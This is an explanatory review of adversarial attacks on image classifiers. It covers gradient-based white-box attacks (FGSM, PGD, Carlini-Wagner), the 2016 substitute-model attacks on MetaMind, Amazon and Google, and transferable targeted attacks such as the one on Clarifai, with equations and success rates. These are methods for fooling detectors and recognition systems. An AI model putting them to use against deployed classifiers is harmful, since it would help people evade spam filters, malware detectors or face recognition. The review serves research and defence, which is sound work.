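# Black-box and targeted adversarial attacks compared with basic perturbation attacks

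## White-box perturbation attacks and the terms for comparing attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too slight for a person to notice, yet the model labels a dog as an airplane. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attackers can also target spam filters, malware detectors and face-recognition systems, where they stand to gain from the mistake.

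Adversarial attacks predate deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed that an attacker with a copy of a model can use its gradients to compute a damaging change to an input. An attack with that much access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose beforehand. Many black-box and targeted attacks reuse the calculations of the simple white-box case.

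### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier takes an input x and returns a label. For an image, x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. Inception v3, a Google network used in many of the early experiments, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the logits, the network's raw scores for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the label C(x) is the class with the highest probability.

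A loss J(x, y) measures how badly the model's output for x fits the label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, then adjusts them to reduce the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. An attacker changes the input image while keeping the parameters fixed.

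Let y be the correct label of x. An altered input x′ is an untargeted adversarial example if

C(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,

and a targeted one if

C(x′) = t and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where t is a wrong label that the attacker fixed in advance. In both cases x′ must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ₚ determines what it limits. Three norms are common. The ℓ₀ norm counts the pixels that differ, however much each changes. The ℓ₂ norm is Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the common ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range.

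All three norms approximate what a person would notice, but none measures it well. They also stop being useful when the perturbation budget is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey and so fool any classifier.

### The attacks of 2013

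The first attack on deep image networks was a targeted one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest ℓ₂ change that would give an image a label of their choosing. The condition C(x′) = t is awkward for an optimiser, because the label stays the same until it suddenly jumps. They therefore replaced it with a smooth penalty and solved

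minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + J(x′, t), with every value of x′ in [0, 1].

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second pulls it toward the label t. The researchers ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, for a series of values of c and kept the closest image that the network labelled t. The paper shows a set of unrelated photographs that the network labels as ostriches after the change.

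The other group worked on detectors with only two classes, legitimate and malicious. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked a detector whose score g(x) is positive for malicious files. They used gradient descent to lower the score while staying within a fixed distance of the original file. A small change in the threshold can catch a file that only just passes as legitimate, so they pushed the score as far below the threshold as the distance limit allowed. Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same with two classes, because there is only one wrong answer, and the attacker can choose between wrong answers only when there are at least three classes.

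### One step along the gradient

Solving an optimisation problem for every image was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Every pixel value moves by the full budget ε, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. The targeted version, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set out beside the original, swaps the label and flips the sign:

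x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

It lowers the loss for the wanted label, where the untargeted version raises the loss for the correct one.

The method takes little computation, yet it caused high error rates. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9% with ε = 0.25, and a stronger network's to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to make the network confidently misclassify one image.

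Their explanation starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. Adding a change η moves the score by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the change η = ε · sign(w) moves the score the most. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n pixels with average absolute weight m, so the effect grows with n even though the budget per pixel stays fixed.

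Suppose a classifier scores a 10,000-pixel picture by multiplying each pixel by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. It labels the picture "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights changes each pixel by the maximum allowed, ε = 0.02, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 lower it by 2. A score of +1 becomes −1, and the label changes from "cat" to "dog".

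An attacker who does not know the weights might choose the signs by coin toss. The contributions are still 0.0002 each, but about half now push the score the wrong way, so most of the effect cancels. The average change in the score is zero, and its typical size is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what an attacker who knows the weights can achieve. A score of +1 ends up near 0.98 or 1.02. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm and differ only in their 10,000 signs. Trying more random patterns does not help much, because the chance that one moves the score by even 0.2 in the wanted direction is below one in 10²².

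The factor of a hundred is √n, so it grows with the size of the image. For an Inception-sized input with equal weights, it would be about 518.

An attacker who lacks the gradient but can see the score can still recover the signs of all the linear model's weights by brightening one pixel at a time and noting whether the score rises or falls. This takes 10,001 queries, including one for the unchanged picture. An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from brightening a pixel this way unless the picture is already at the decision boundary.

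Goodfellow and colleagues also found that random changes were weak in a real network. They trained the digit classifier on images with random noise of ±ε on each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign images, hardly better than the ordinary network's 89.4%.

Researchers dispute whether the linear picture explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, since designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict the strict form of this claim. The networks tested are piecewise linear, and the path from a clean image to its gradient-sign version crosses many linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. But Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between a clean image and an adversarial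 one, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, which is all the cancellation argument requires. The linear example is more useful for explaining why knowing the direction matters so much than as a full account of where adversarial examples come from.

### Repeated steps

Because a deep network is not exactly linear, the gradient at the clean image becomes a worse guide the further the attacker moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dealt with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh each time. The method is now usually called I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM:

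x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)) }.

Clip moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keeps the image valid. The paper sets the step α to one brightness level out of 255. For a budget of 16 levels, its rule gives 20 steps, four more than are needed to reach the edge. The targeted version again replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus.

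They added a target because ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack often only made the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which is usually very different from the true class.

Mądry and colleagues treated the same procedure as a general method for finding the allowed change δ that makes J(x + δ, y) as large as possible. They called it projected gradient descent (PGD) and began each run at a random point within the budget instead of at the clean image. A random start guards against an unlucky path, but the starting point mattered less than expected. Runs from 100,000 starting points around a single image ended in many different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That made PGD a standard test and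 the usual source of examples for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks made against it. The conjecture does not cover models whose gradients carry no useful information.

Repeating the gradient step makes an attack much more effective against the model that supplies the gradients. In tests by Wang and colleagues with a budget of 16/255, FGSM fooled a ResNet-50 network on 49.2% of images, and ten steps of I-FGSM fooled it on 99.6%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reported in 2016 that the untargeted iterated attack was less effective against Inception v3 than the one aimed at the least likely class. At the same budget, the network's accuracy was 25.9% under the untargeted attack and 0.7% under the targeted one. Later implementations of the untargeted attack do not have this weakness. The 0.7% is the share of images the network still labeled correctly, not the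 share it gave the target label.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the question of 2013, the smallest change that produces a chosen label, and worked through the details of the optimisation. Their ℓ₂ attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The inner expression is the lead of the strongest rival class over the target class t. While this lead is positive, the attack has not succeeded, and minimising f reduces the lead. Once class t is ahead by a margin κ, f stops falling and only the size of the change matters. With κ = 0 the result lies just across the decision boundary, and a larger κ produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change. An untargeted version reverses the margin, f(x′) = max( Z_y(x′) − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ(x′), −κ ), and succeeds when any other class overtakes the correct one. Carlini and Wagner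 regarded an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for each incorrect class and keeping the closest result.

They also wrote x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can take any value while the pixel values in x′ stay between 0 and 1. They used logits where earlier work had used cross-entropy, because the cross-entropy gradient toward another class can be tiny around a clean image that the network classifies with confidence. In their measurements, this gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c balances the two terms over the whole path.

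The gain was largest against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation works by making the logits so large that the softmax gradient often rounds to zero. An attack that uses the logits directly does not depend on that gradient and succeeded on every image.

Carlini and Wagner's attack needs far more computation than FGSM. In their comparison of objective functions, they tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, whereas FGSM needs one gradient. Still, none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image, and when the attacker owns the model, no one else limits the number of steps.

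Their tests on Inception v3 are the clearest early measure of how hard it is for an attacker with full access to the model to force a chosen answer. Each cell gives the success rate and, if any attempts succeeded, the average size of the change needed.

| Attack in Carlini and Wagner's tests | Any wrong answer | Random chosen answer | Least likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
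| I-FGSM, ℓ∞ | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ₂ | 100%, 0.32 | 100%, 0.96 | 100%, 2.22 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ₀ (pixels) | 100%, 48 | 100%, 410 | 100%, 5,200 |

A single gradient step is good enough to move an image out of its correct class but almost useless for moving it into a particular one. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so a straight line away from the correct class soon reaches one of them. Reaching a chosen class takes repeated steps because the attack has to follow the curve of the network. With those steps, a white-box attacker nearly always succeeds, but the ℓ₂ distance is three times that of an untargeted attack for a random class and about seven times for the least likely class. Even then, the ℓ∞ change is only 0.01, well below the limit of 16/255 that is common today.

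Success rates are hard to interpret without the perturbation budget and the rule for counting successes. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% for untargeted FGSM, while Wang and colleagues measured 49.2%, but the two studies used different networks and different rules. Carlini and Wagner searched for the ε that worked best on each image and counted a success however large the change had to be, whereas Wang and colleagues fixed one budget for all images. Kurakin and colleagues reported an error rate of 63% to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet, which includes images that the network would have misclassified without any attack.

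### Access, goal, queries and budget

To compare two attacks, we need to know what each attacker sees, what outcome counts as success, how many queries each attacker may send, and how much each may change the input.

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. A score-based attacker submits an input and sees the resulting probabilities or logits, while a decision-based attacker sees only the final label. An attacker who cannot query the victim must work on a surrogate, a different model that stands in for it, and hope that the result carries over. NIST adds an intermediate grey-box category, which includes, for instance, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

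How strong a defence appears depends heavily on the attacker's access to the network. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks on small photographs kept 45.8% accuracy against PGD images computed on the network itself, and 64.2% against PGD images computed on a separately trained copy. A defender who reported only the higher number would be describing accuracy against a weaker attacker than the network may face.

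An attack's goal, targeted or untargeted, is independent of the attacker's access to the model, though some combinations are much harder than others. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues was white-box and targeted, and DeepFool, which came later, is white-box and untargeted. Targeted attacks are therefore not a later, black-box refinement of untargeted white-box attacks, as people sometimes suggest. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists gradient-based, score-based, decision-based and transfer-based attacks, each in targeted and untargeted forms.

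The number of queries matters only for attackers who must query the victim's model to build the attack. A white-box attacker works on a private copy and sends the victim only the finished image. A score-based attacker who estimated one gradient by changing each of Inception's 268,203 input values separately would need at least that many queries, and ten steps of I-FGSM would take about 2.7 million. NIST calls reducing this number the main challenge for black-box attacks, and notes that recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000. A larger perturbation budget usually lets the attacker use fewer queries, because a less accurate estimate of the gradient direction is enough.

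An attacker who cannot query the target model relies on transferability, which the earliest papers already reported. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network also fooled networks with different architectures and networks trained on different data. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records both findings alongside their method. Goodfellow and colleagues considered transfer the strangest fact about adversarial examples and proposed their linear account partly to explain it. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues reported that images made in many small steps transferred to other models less well than images made in a single step, although the many-step attack was stronger against the model that supplied the gradients.

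Biggio and colleagues had by then described how an attacker might use a surrogate. Their "limited knowledge" attacker knows what features the detector reads and what type of classifier it is, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate and follows the surrogate's gradient. Far from any training data, the surrogate's score is a poor predictor of the victim's, so they added a term that pulls the altered file toward known legitimate ones. They also advised the attacker to send the collected samples to the victim wherever possible and train the surrogate on the labels it returned.

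## The 2016 attack on MetaMind, Amazon and Google through a substitute model

The attacker that Biggio and colleagues described had to gather enough suitable data to train a surrogate. For an image network, that can mean tens of thousands of labelled pictures, which an outsider seldom has. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how to start with about a hundred. The attacker computes the remaining training images, gets their labels by querying the victim, and trains a surrogate, called a substitute, on the results. The researchers used substitutes to fool a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that offered deep learning as an online service, and then classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

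The attacker sees only the victim's label for each query. Amazon's service also returned confidence values, but the researchers discarded them to keep the attacker realistically weak. The attacker also knows what kind of input the victim takes and which classes it distinguishes, which is enough to choose a suitable type of substitute, such as a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole picture.

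### Building a training set from the victim's labels

An attacker can't copy a classifier by querying every possible input. Even for MNIST digits, which have 28 by 28 pixels and 256 brightness levels, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, so the attacker has to choose a few thousand. Papernot and colleagues first tried random Gaussian noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the victim normally receives. The victim still labels each noise image, but those labels reveal little about where it separates a 3 from an 8.

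Their alternative starts from real images and works outward:

1. Collect a small starting set, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Query the victim for the label of each image.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. Use the substitute's gradients to make one new image from each image in the set, and add the new images to the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, label and train once more, then run a white-box attack on the final substitute.

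Step 4 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If Sₖ is the set of images in round k, F the substitute and O(x) the victim's label for x, the next set is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { x + λ · sign( J_F(x)[O(x)] ) : x in Sₖ }.

The Jacobian J_F(x) is a table with one row for each class. Each row gives the rates at which the substitute's probability for that class changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker takes the row for the label that the victim returned, then brightens pixels with positive entries and darkens pixels with negative entries by λ, usually 0.1.

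The calculation resembles FGSM, but the attacker uses it to choose the next query, and it doesn't require a gradient from the victim. Suppose the victim labels an image as a 3. The attacker changes the image in the direction that most affects the substitute's probability for "3" and sends the result to the victim. If the victim labels the new image as an 8, the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place, and the next round of training corrects it.

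Each round doubles the set, so a starting set of n images needs n · 2ᵏ queries after k rounds. From 100 images, three rounds take 800 queries, six take 6,400 and ten take 102,400. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made two changes to this method in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They reversed the sign of λ every three rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values past the valid range. After nine rounds against a neural network, the substitute and victim agreed on 89.28% of test digits, up from 78.01% without the reversal. They also stopped the doubling after the third round and added only 400 randomly chosen images in each later round. This reduced the total for ten rounds to 3,600 queries, and agreement was 82.90%.

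### The MetaMind experiment

The researchers opened a MetaMind account, uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and let the service train a classifier. After 36 hours they had a model with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its architecture or how the service had trained it.

They then attacked it with two substitutes. The first started from 150 images in MNIST's test set. The victim had not trained on these images, but they came from the same source as its training data. To check that the attack did not depend on this similarity, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and started the second substitute from those. After six rounds, the first substitute classified 81.20% of the test digits correctly and the second 67.00%. The second needed 6,400 queries and, by the same doubling rule, the first needed 9,600.

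Finally, they used FGSM on each substitute to perturb all 10,000 test digits, with ε = 0.3, and submitted the resulting images to MetaMind. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second. Both figures include the roughly 5% of digits that the model would have misclassified without any attack.

The perturbation budget was large, nearly five times the 16/255 that is common for photographs, although people could still read the digits. Against a similar target model that the researchers had trained on their own machine, the attack's success rate fell from 85.22% at ε = 0.5 to 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

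The same method worked on German road signs, a set of small colour images in 43 classes. Another locally trained victim misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs. The saving in data was less clear here, because two of the three substitutes started from 1,000 images, and six rounds of doubling bring that to 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 images in the victim's own training set.

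### Amazon and Google with 800 queries

For the other two attacks, the researchers uploaded MNIST to their own accounts at Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API. Amazon returned a model with 92.17% accuracy, and Google returned one with about 92%. Each attack started from 100 test digits. The researchers tried both neural networks and logistic regression as substitutes. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class and applies a softmax. The altered digits were again made with FGSM at ε = 0.3, and the table gives the share that each victim misclassified.

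| Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both changes | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's service used logistic regression, which explains its result. A linear substitute had the same form as the victim, and FGSM works especially well on linear models. The researchers learned this from Amazon's documentation only after the attack. Google did not disclose its method, so the high rate there is better evidence that the attacker need not know what kind of model the victim is.

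*Transferability in Machine Learning* also tested victims that have no usable gradient. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training image, and a neural-network substitute agreed with it on 85.67% of test digits when λ changed sign. Decision trees were harder to copy, with agreement never exceeding 63%. Agreement also depended on the type of substitute. Support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, learned to imitate other support vector machines but agreed with a neural network on only 11.98% of digits.

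### Why an inaccurate copy can be enough

MetaMind's model misclassified almost as many adversarial images made with the trackpad substitute as with the other substitute, although the trackpad substitute got a third of the test digits wrong. Papernot and colleagues had designed the augmentation to approximate the victim's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximise the substitute's accuracy. An attacker starts with an image that the victim classifies correctly and needs to find a direction to perturb it in that changes the victim's label. Two models can disagree about many difficult digits and still have decision boundaries in similar directions from an ordinary digit.

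An attack can work even if the substitute's directions only partly match the target's. In the linear cat-and-dog example above, an attacker who knew all 10,000 signs could lower the score by 2. If a substitute gives the right sign for 60% of the pixels, 6,000 changes lower the score and 4,000 raise it, for a net drop of 0.4, which is twenty times the typical effect of random signs. With 75% of the signs right, the score falls by 1, enough to bring a score of +1 down to the boundary.

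The researchers tested whether real substitutes share gradient signs with their victim. They trained a victim on their own machine so that they could compute its gradients, then compared the signs of the loss gradient in both models for 10,000 digits. If the signs were independent, the share of images on which both were positive at a given pixel would equal the product of each model's share. A chi-square statistic adds up the departures from this rule over all the pixels. It was 596 for a pair of random sign patterns and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The agreement was strongest in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and increased with more rounds of substitute training.

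This shows that the gradients are related, but the size of the statistic does not predict how well an attack will work. At ε = 0.4, images from the substitute with the highest value fooled the victim 61.17% of the time, while images from the substitute with the lowest value fooled it 75.74% of the time. The researchers offered the correlation as an intuition for why adversarial examples transfer and left a formal account to later work.

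The substitute's accuracy also matters more than the paper suggests. The researchers trained nine substitute architectures against one digit classifier, and the correlation between accuracy and success works out at about 0.88. The three networks without convolutional layers were the least accurate and fooled the victim on only 43% to 54% of images. The most accurate substitute had the same architecture as the victim and was also the most successful. In the road-sign test, however, the least accurate substitute did as well as the others or better, and the researchers concluded that accuracy and transfer were not strongly linked.

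Making an approximate copy of a model takes far fewer queries than making an exact one. An earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues needed 108,200 label queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small neural network. Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters.

### Defences on the victim

A substitute learns from the victim's labels, so it does not necessarily acquire a defence that works by changing the victim's gradients. Defensive distillation, for instance, stops FGSM when an attacker runs it directly on the distilled model. The researchers trained an ordinary substitute on the distilled model's labels and ran FGSM on the substitute. The attack succeeded at every distillation setting they tried. They called this weakness gradient masking, meaning that the defence hides the direction of an attack without removing the adversarial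 examples.

Adversarial training gave mixed results. The researchers trained digit classifiers on FGSM images with a perturbation budget of 0.15 or 0.3, then attacked the classifiers directly and through a substitute model.

| Budget in training | Budget in the attack | Success of FGSM run on the victim | Success of FGSM run on the substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
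| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

When the model was trained on the smaller perturbations, the attack worked better without access to the victim's gradients than with it, a sign that the gradients had become misleading. Training on perturbations of 0.3 stopped nearly all attacks of that size, with or without gradient access. The paper's claim to evade defences therefore holds for distillation and for adversarial training on small perturbations, but not for adversarial training on perturbations as large as the attacker's. Every attack in the table takes a single step, so the 0.91% figure does not show how well the model would resist I-FGSM or PGD.

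The researchers could not run proper adversarial training on Google's service because it did not let them generate new adversarial images at each training step. Instead, they added a batch of adversarial digits to the training data and had the service train a new model. That model misclassified 94.2% of the adversarial images made with a new substitute after three rounds and all of them after six.

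### From digits to photographs

All these attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The paper's opening example is more specific, a stop sign that a network labels as a yield sign. As the budget grew, MetaMind's model labelled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s. At ε = 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, so an attacker who wanted a 3 labelled as a 1 would nearly always have failed.

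The companies trained the target models on data that the researchers had chosen and uploaded. The researchers did not know the models' design, but their tests did not show that the attack would work on a model trained on a company's own private data. The images were also small and simple. *MAZE* (2020), which proposes another way of copying models, describes Jacobian-based augmentation as effective on datasets like MNIST but tending to produce less accurate copies on more complex data.

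In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the 2016 method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 150,000 label queries. It succeeded in 7% to 11% of untargeted attacks and 2% to 3% of targeted ones. They first trained their own substitute on images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, using the class names as prompts. With this substitute, 64% to 71% of untargeted attacks succeeded. Targeted attacks succeeded 16% of the time with FGSM and 71% with I-FGSM, so they again worked much better with repeated steps.

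Copying a victim model's ordinary behaviour has become much easier, at least on CIFAR-10. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used only labels to train a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It agreed with a ResNet-34 victim on 82.50% of unaltered test images after 1,000 queries and 93.40% after 45,000. With generated images instead of real ones, agreement was 66.32% and 77.28%, respectively. The study did not measure how many adversarial examples transferred.

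There is much less evidence for larger models. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. All but two used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images) or CIFAR-10, and none attacked a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Attacks that relied on artificial images usually needed millions of queries. Poorly matched data also remains a problem. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), copies of a medical-image classifier reached only 37% to 40% accuracy when they were trained with unrelated query images.

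Public models and image generators now provide much of what the 2016 attacker had to learn from the victim model. Shi and colleagues' substitute was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before it received any labels from the victim, and 200,000 queries raised its accuracy only to 87.86%. An attacker who starts with a model this accurate may skip the queries and use a ready-made surrogate.

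## Targeted images that transfer between models, from 2016 to 2026

An attacker who sends no queries can neither correct the surrogate nor test an image before using it, so the attack depends entirely on transferability. Until late 2016, researchers had measured transferability mostly on small pictures such as MNIST digits and had counted any wrong answer as a success. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the first extensive test on ImageNet photographs in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They were also the first to study whether a label chosen by the attacker carries over from one model to another.

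### One surrogate at a time

The researchers downloaded five trained networks: three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, so the networks' ordinary errors could not inflate the results. For each photograph, they manually chose a target label with a very different meaning, such as "sea lion" for a pug.

They then ran Adam, a standard optimiser, for 100 steps on one network's loss. They set no explicit limit on the change and controlled its size through the optimiser's step size. Their measure of size was the root mean square deviation (RMSD), the typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255:

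RMSD = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N ),

where N is the number of pixel values. With small steps the RMSD was between 1.2 and 1.6. Untargeted images of this kind always fooled the surrogate, but the other four networks still labelled 84% to 100% of them correctly. With larger steps the RMSD rose to about 23, and 61% to 95% of the untargeted images then fooled another network. Random noise of the same size fooled the networks on only 14% to 33% of images. An RMSD of 23 is a large change by later standards, since an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 cannot produce an RMSD above 16.

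The targeted images had about the same RMSD. The surrogate gave the chosen label every time, but other networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the images. With the chosen label anywhere in the other network's top five predictions counted as a success, the highest rate was 11%. A single gradient step toward the target produced the chosen label on only 1% of images, even on the network that supplied the gradient.

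### Four surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool one more. They therefore computed each image against an ensemble of four networks and tested it on the fifth. For networks with output probabilities J₁ to J_k, weights αᵢ that sum to one, and a target label t, the attack solves

minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′)[t] ) + λ · d(x′, x).

The first term is small when the weighted average probability of the target label is high, and the second penalises distance from the original image. They gave the four networks equal weights, set λ to zero as before, and added up the four networks' updates in each of 100 iterations. The table shows how often each network gave the target label when it was left out of the ensemble.

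| Victim | Chosen label, one surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates | Any wrong label, four surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

The improvement came from using several networks rather than from altering the images more heavily. The targeted ensemble images did have a higher RMSD, about 30 instead of 23, but when the researchers repeated the single-surrogate attack with an RMSD of about 31, the chosen label still carried over in only 0% to 5% of cases. The untargeted ensemble images needed less change than before, with an RMSD of about 17.

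The results for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet probably better indicate how well targeted images would transfer to an unfamiliar model, because the ensemble contained no model closely related to either. When a ResNet was the victim, the ensemble still contained two other ResNets.

The ensemble attack did not always produce the chosen label on the ensemble's own members either. Its success rates on them ranged from 63% to 99%, which its loss function helps to explain. The loss is the negative logarithm of the networks' average probability for the target label. Suppose three networks give that label a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.001. The average is about 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29, so fooling the fourth network as well could reduce the loss by at most 0.29. Averaging the four separate losses instead would give 1.73, almost all of it from the fourth network. Later ensemble attacks often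 average the losses or the logits for this reason.

### The test on Clarifai

The researchers knew much less about the model run by Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. They did not know its architecture or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They also sent it no queries while making the images, unlike the attackers of MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

They submitted the 100 original photographs to Clarifai and judged the returned labels correct. They then submitted 100 targeted images made on VGG-16 alone and 100 made on an ensemble of four networks. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the VGG-16 images and labels close to the target for 2%. For the ensemble images, the figures were 76% and 18%. For a picture of rose hips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". For the pug with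 the target "sea lion", it returned "sea seal" and "ocean".

The researchers judged which labels were close enough to the target, and Clarifai returned several labels per image, which gave each image several chances to match. The images made with the ensemble were also changed more than those made with VGG-16, with an RMSD of 30.7 compared with 23.6. The check on distortion covered only the five downloaded networks, so it is less certain how much of the rise from 2% to 18% on Clarifai came from the ensemble rather than the larger changes. Still, it is hard to attribute a label as specific as "temple" for a photograph of fruit to general damage to the picture.

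### Why a chosen label is harder to carry over

Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the networks' gradients. A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The averages for pairs of different networks were between 0.01 and 0.04, even among the three ResNets. They concluded that the directions were almost orthogonal, contrary to the idea that similar models share one damaging direction because they have learned similar weights.

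Although the networks' directions are almost orthogonal, they are still related. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive as often as negative. The measured average cosines are 4 to 16 times larger and all positive. The networks therefore share a weak common direction, which a small change to the image exploits poorly but a larger one can exploit enough to cause a mistake.

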